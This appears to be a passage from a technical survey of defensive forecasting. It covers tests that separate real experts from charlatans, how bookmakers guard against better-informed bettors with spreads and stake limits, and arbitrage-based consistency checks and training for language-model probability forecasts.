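Economists who study expert testing look at the same result from the point of view of a client who wants to know whether a supposed expert knows anything, so a useful test must fail people who know nothing. Sandroni's theorem shows that a charlatan can pass any finite test that true experts reliably pass. Olszewski and Sandroni write in *A nonmanipulable test* (2009) that such a test "has essentially no capacity to reject a strategic expert". Foster and Vohra see Sandroni's theorem as evidence against the idea that data alone can verify a theory.

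This criticism assumes that the expert is trying to game the test. Many real forecasters don't try to, or do it badly. Foster and Vohra cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of pundits between 1985 and 2005, in which a simple calibration test showed that both optimists and pessimists were poorly calibrated. Optimists gave a 65 percent chance to rosy scenarios that came true 15 percent of the time, and pessimists gave a 70 percent chance to bleak ones that came true 12 percent of the time.

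Clients can also compare experts with each other. Yossi Feinberg and Colin Stewart proposed a cross-calibration test, which checks how often it rains for each combination of the experts' forecasts. If it rains every other day, an expert who always says 50 percent passes an ordinary calibration test. But if a second expert says 100 percent before each rainy day and 0 percent before each dry one, the first expert fails the cross-calibration test, because it rains every time the first says 50 percent and the second says 100 percent.

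According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), an expert who knows the true process is certain to pass this test whatever the others do. If such an expert is present, a charlatan has a chance of passing only for a topologically small set of processes. But Olszewski and Sandroni showed that if none of the experts knows the true process, each can independently produce false forecasts that pass a comparative test.

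Another approach replaces the test with a contract whose payment depends on the outcome. *Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (2023) studies when a client can design a contract that experts accept and charlatans turn down. This sometimes becomes possible when the expert can gather information after signing, because the chance to learn more makes the contract worth more to the expert.

People who need forecasts, and do not have to choose an expert, can reply that a test anyone can pass is good news, because they can learn from it how to produce forecasts that pass. Foster and Vohra partly support this view. They point out that people care about the results of acting on a forecast, which may be good even if the forecaster does not know the true chances.

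They also warn that experts can game measures of results. Fund managers, for example, can use derivatives to hide large risks and look good for years. A manager who sells insurance against a disaster that has a 5 percent chance of happening each year has about a 60 percent chance of ten good years in a row.

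## Defending against a chosen class of adversaries in practice

To use defensive forecasting against real bettors, a forecaster needs a description of their strategies, enough computing power to run them, bets that change gradually with the price, outcomes that arrive soon, and access to everything the bettors can see. Computing power is the easiest of these to buy, and missing information is the hardest to make up for.

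### Describing the class

The bound on a mixture covers only the strategies in it. A bookmaker can include rules that use past scores and published odds, but not a rule based on a data source the bookmaker has never heard of.

If the strategies share a common form, Forecaster can defend against infinitely many of them without listing them. K29 does this with a kernel, and Farina and Perdomo extend the approach to forecasts with many outcomes. In one of their examples, Forecaster predicts the next word of a text, and each test is a linear function of a numerical summary of the words so far. If the summary and the test's weights both have length 1, the average error after 10,000 words is at most 0.04.

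Forecaster can also replace the list with a learning program that searches the class for rules that would have predicted past errors. *Defensive Boosting for Online Probabilistic Forecasting* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) combines such a program with a bettor who checks whether the forecasts are too extreme or not extreme enough. Forecaster then chooses each forecast so that the combined bet cannot gain. In the long run, the forecasts' Brier score is almost as good as that of the best weighted sum of rules in the class, provided the weights are not too large.

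In tests on four real data sets, the method had the best Brier score on two and came very close to the best on the other two. The rival methods each maintain 100 learners and took 20 to 66 times as long per round.

The method also shows when the class is too narrow. If the forecasts stay poor, Forecaster can weight each past round by the size of its forecast error. Noarov and Roth prove that no rule in the class predicts these weighted outcomes much better than chance, so Forecaster needs a richer class. The method requires a good learner for the class, which may be slow or unavailable if the rules are complicated.

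### What 1,000 strategies cost

Suppose Forecaster lists 1,000 strategies and each takes a millisecond to compute its stake at one price. A search with 20 halvings then takes 20,000 stake calculations, or 20 seconds, per round. If the strategies start with equal shares of the capital and the search is exact, none can multiply its capital by more than 1,000. Rounding in the search raises this limit to about 1,010 over 10,000 rounds, provided that each strategy's stake per unit of capital changes no faster than the price.

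The table shows what happens if the class grows to a million strategies.

| | 1,000 strategies | 1,000,000 strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Stake calculations per round | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Computing time per round | 20 seconds | 5.6 hours |
| Limit on each strategy's capital | 1,000-fold | 1,000,000-fold |
| Limit on average growth over 10,000 rounds | 0.07% per round | 0.14% per round |

One processor could still handle the larger class if Forecaster makes one forecast a day. To forecast every second, Forecaster would need 20 processors for the smaller class and 20,000 for the larger one. The limit on average growth only doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the number of strategies.

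Forecaster can preserve more of the defence against the original 1,000 strategies by dividing half of the capital equally among them and the other half equally among the 999,000 new ones. Each original strategy can then multiply its capital at most 2,000-fold, and each new one at most about 2 million-fold.

Many strategies also take less computation to simulate than this. If each strategy computes its own probability q and stakes its capital times q − p, the safe forecast is the average of these probabilities weighted by capital, so Forecaster needs to compute each q only once per round. For 1,000 strategies, this takes one second instead of 20.

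How much Forecaster can lose depends on how many of the strategies belong to real bettors. If all 1,000 do, and each bettor starts with $1, Forecaster never loses money overall. If only one does, Forecaster's gains from the other 999 are imaginary, and the real bettor could win up to $999.

These figures assume a short list of fast strategies. Covering every polynomial-time strategy, as a logical inductor does, remains impractical.

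### Sudden jumps and late outcomes

Real bettors often use thresholds, such as an order to buy 100 tickets at 0.40 or less. If such orders make the total stake jump past zero, Forecaster can pick randomly between two neighbouring prices and hide the choice from Reality.

A forecaster who takes actual bets can also fill only part of an order. Suppose one bettor wants to buy 100 tickets at 0.40 or less and another wants to sell 60 at 0.40 or more. At a price of 0.40, Forecaster can buy the 60 tickets and sell them to the first bettor. The two trades cancel, so Forecaster has nothing at risk.

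When outcomes arrive late, Forecaster has to keep making forecasts before it can correct earlier errors. If each outcome arrives within 30 days, Forecaster can run 30 copies of K29 and use each copy every thirtieth day. Each copy then has the outcomes of all its earlier forecasts before it makes another. This multiplies the bound on the total error by √30, or about 5.5. After 10,000 days, the bound on the smooth calibration error rises from 163 to about 890, or 0.09 per forecast.

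This does not help with questions that take years to settle. Until the outcomes arrive, Forecaster can only check whether the forecasts are consistent with each other.

### A bettor who knows more

Suppose the chance of rain is 50 percent every day, given everything Forecaster can see. A bettor has a private radar that is right 70 percent of the time. The bettor buys a ticket if the radar shows rain and sells one otherwise. Even if Forecaster knows this rule, it cannot compute the stake without the radar reading, and no forecast is safe against both possible stakes.

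If Forecaster announces 0.5, the bettor gains 0.5 with probability 70 percent and loses 0.5 otherwise, for an average gain of 0.2 per ticket. A bettor who risks 40 percent of their capital each day would typically multiply it about 3,700-fold in 100 days. Ville's inequality does not rule this out, because it assumes the forecasts are correct given everything the bettor knows.

The table compares the remedies for a bettor who wants to trade one ticket a day.

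| Remedy | Bettor's average gain per day | When Forecaster learns the radar reading |
|---|---|---|
| None (price of 0.50) | 0.20 | after the bet |
| Learn the stake before quoting | 0 | before the forecast |
| Sell at 0.52, buy at 0.48 | 0.18 | after the bet |
| Sell at 0.70, buy at 0.30 | 0 | never |
| Limit of 0.1 tickets | 0.02 | after the bet |
| Refuse the bet unseen | 0 | never |

Forecaster does not need the radar if the bettor has to reveal how the stakes will depend on the forecast before Forecaster announces it. If the bettor offers to buy below 0.7 and sell above it, Forecaster announces 0.7. The bettor gains nothing, and the forecasts' average Brier score improves from 0.25 to 0.21.

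A bettor who cannot gain has no reason to take part. Forecaster could pay bettors for their information, or collect orders from many bettors and set one price for all of them, which lets an informed bettor win money from the others. A bettor who is willing to lose money can also distort the forecast. For example, an offer to buy one ticket at any price forces a forecast of 1 if nobody else is betting.

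Forecaster can instead set a spread, selling tickets for more than they pay to buy them back. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2008) describes Peter Walley's theory of imprecise probability, which represents a person's beliefs by the highest price they would pay for a bet and the lowest price at which they would sell it. A wide gap between the two can mean that the person does not know enough to name a single price.

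Economists have long explained spreads as protection against better-informed traders. *How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) recounts that an informed trader does not trade if the spread is at least as large as the trader's advantage. In the example, tickets are worth 0.7 to the bettor on days when the radar shows rain and 0.3 on other days, so the bettor cannot profit by buying at 0.70 or selling at 0.30.

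A narrower spread can be enough if some bettors know nothing special. Let a be the fraction of bets that come from people with the radar, and let h be the distance of each price from 0.5. Forecaster loses 0.2 − h on average to each informed bettor and gains h from each of the others, so Forecaster breaks even when

a(0.2 − h) = (1 − a)h, which gives h = 0.2a.

Prices of 0.48 and 0.52 are enough to break even if 10 percent of the bets are informed, but they have to be 0.40 and 0.60 if half are. The spread is proportional to the share of informed bets, and *Axiomatic Market Making* (2026) derives the same relationship from general principles. If every bettor has the radar, the break-even spread leaves nobody with a reason to trade. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (2026) notes that earlier models rely on uninformed traders to avoid this.

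Unlike a defensive forecast, a spread protects Forecaster only on average and only if Forecaster has judged the bettors' information correctly. Against a bettor who knows the outcome, the only safe prices are 1 for selling tickets and 0 for buying them.

A limit on stakes slows the losses but doesn't stop them. A bettor who can trade at most one ticket a day can't raise the stakes as their capital grows, but still gains about 20 on average over 100 days.

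Bookmakers use such limits widely. Operators restricted 643,779 of almost 15 million accounts in 2024, or 4.31 percent, according to Gambling Commission data reported by the British law firm Wiggin. The most common restriction was a stake limit, which applied to 2.68 percent of active accounts (SBC News, 2025). Almost 60 percent of customers with a stake limit could bet no more than a tenth of what they wanted (Racing Post, *Staking restrictions and account closures*).

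Bookmakers also limit bettors who have no private information. *Beating the bookies with their own numbers* (2017) treated bookmakers' published odds as estimates of the true probabilities and used them to choose bets. The strategy made money until some bookmakers severely limited the accounts, a few weeks after real-money betting began. A bookmaker could have run the same rule and adjusted its odds, as a defensive forecaster would.

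Refusing every bet is completely safe, but then nobody can test the forecasts by betting, and Forecaster learns nothing from what the bettors know.

### Arbitrage checks on language models

Language models now make forecasts on many subjects, and researchers have tested these forecasts against a limited class of bettors called arbitrageurs, who look for Dutch books among logically related questions. The test requires no private information, and researchers can run it before the outcomes are known.

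*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) uses ten checks. The simplest requires the probabilities of an event and its negation to sum to 1. Others compare the forecasts for a question and its paraphrase, or the probability of "A and B" with the probability of A times the probability of B given A.

They measured each violation by the profit an arbitrageur could guarantee against a market maker who starts from the model's probabilities and moves the prices as people trade. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6 for an event and its negation allow a profit of about 0.01, which they set as the threshold for failing. The sum of forecasts of 0.89 and 0.01 is also off by 0.1, but these allow a profit of about 0.057 because errors matter more near 0 and 1.

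Their repair program, ArbitrageForecaster, works as follows:

1. Write questions that are logically related to the original one.
2. Ask the model for a forecast on each.
3. Find the consistent forecasts with which an arbitrageur would make the largest guaranteed profit.
4. Report the new forecast for the original question.

Applying the program once may not make a model's forecasts consistent. Suppose the model gives 0.5 for a question, 0.6 for a paraphrase and 0.7 for a paraphrase of the paraphrase. The program averages neighbouring forecasts, so it reports about 0.55 for the question and 0.65 for the first paraphrase. These forecasts still differ, but applying the program to its own output brings them closer.

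Repeated repairs quickly become expensive. With all ten checks, one level of repair takes 49 model calls per question, and r levels take 49ʳ. Paleka and colleagues estimated that even with the inexpensive model GPT-4o-mini, one level would cost about $0.02 per question and four levels about $2,500. They therefore tried only a few checks. The table gives their results on questions based on news articles. Lower values are better throughout.

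| Repair | Violation of the repaired check, before and after | Average violation of all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation, four levels | 0.036, 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Paraphrase, four levels | 0.013, 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Expected evidence, four times | 0.015, 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each repair improved consistency on the check it targeted, but the negation repair made the forecasts less accurate and less consistent overall. Paleka and colleagues concluded that repairs do not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. The expected-evidence repair is a partial exception, since it reduced the average violation of all ten checks. The expected-evidence check requires, for example, that a party's chance of winning an election equal the weighted average of its chances with and without a recession. The repair may help because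 it brings relevant considerations into the forecast.

Making forecasts consistent can improve their total score but worsen the score on the original question. Suppose a model gives 0.9 for an event and 0.3 for its negation, and these are corrected to 0.8 and 0.2 so that they sum to 1. The sum of the two squared errors falls by 0.02 whether or not the event happens. But if it happens, the squared error of the forecast for the event itself rises from 0.01 to 0.04.

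These results come from 2024 models. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B to forecast events accurately, without training it for consistency. Arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' checks fell by 15 percent overall, but consistency on negation got worse.

### Testing for every Dutch book at once

Ten checks can miss some inconsistencies. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using a linear program to compute the largest possible Dutch book against all of a model's answers. If the result is zero, no other coherence test can find a fault in the same answers.

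Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, did this for 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model for the probabilities of 14 related events about a stock's next daily return, with each question in a separate session. One model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 for two neighbouring ranges and 0.8167 for the two combined. An arbitrageur who buys a third of a ticket on each range and sells a third of one on the combination gains 0.011 whatever happens.

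The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The more coherent models also tended to be more accurate, but Brier scores differed much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

The profit against GPT-OSS-120B almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one session. This resembles a forecaster learning the stake before quoting a probability, because the model had every question an arbitrageur might combine. Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, since the model gave the same answer all five times for 95 percent of the questions. Irrelevant remarks, including one that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent, made the model easier to exploit.

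The same test works for distant events. For daily returns two, five and ten years ahead, the guaranteed profit was between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar, so the test showed that the forecasts were inconsistent years before anyone could check their accuracy.

### Training a model against a trader

A developer can also train a model to resist a chosen class of arbitrageurs. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) defines classes by the number of statements a trader may combine. For any fixed number, a program can check all allowed combinations in polynomial time. Checking for every possible Dutch book is NP-complete, so nobody knows a fast general method.

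Dragonevskiy trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to answer factual questions and penalized it by the profit of the best trader in a chosen class. Traders in this class could bet on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats, one Russian and one English. In the first experiment, half the runs produced consistent but uninformative answers, such as 50 percent for everything. Dragonevskiy then added a penalty for inaccurate probabilities. The table shows averages over ten runs.

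| | Untrained | Trained on facts only | Trained against the trader and for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit from negations | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Profit from different formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Profit from chains of comparisons | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The defence carried over to chains of comparisons (if A is taller than B and B is taller than C, then A is taller than C), a kind of bet outside the chosen class that the trader never made during training. The accuracy penalty alone did not reduce the profit from different formats, so training against the trader was responsible for that reduction.

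Another version replaced the exact trader with a small network that had to find profitable combinations among decoys. The network learned to put about 75 percent of its budget on the profitable ones, and the model became about as hard to exploit as it had with the exact trader. So a developer may not have to mark every valid combination in advance.

The method was less stable on a model with 7 billion parameters. Profit from negations fell to zero, but in one of the four runs the model answered only 51 percent of new factual questions correctly.
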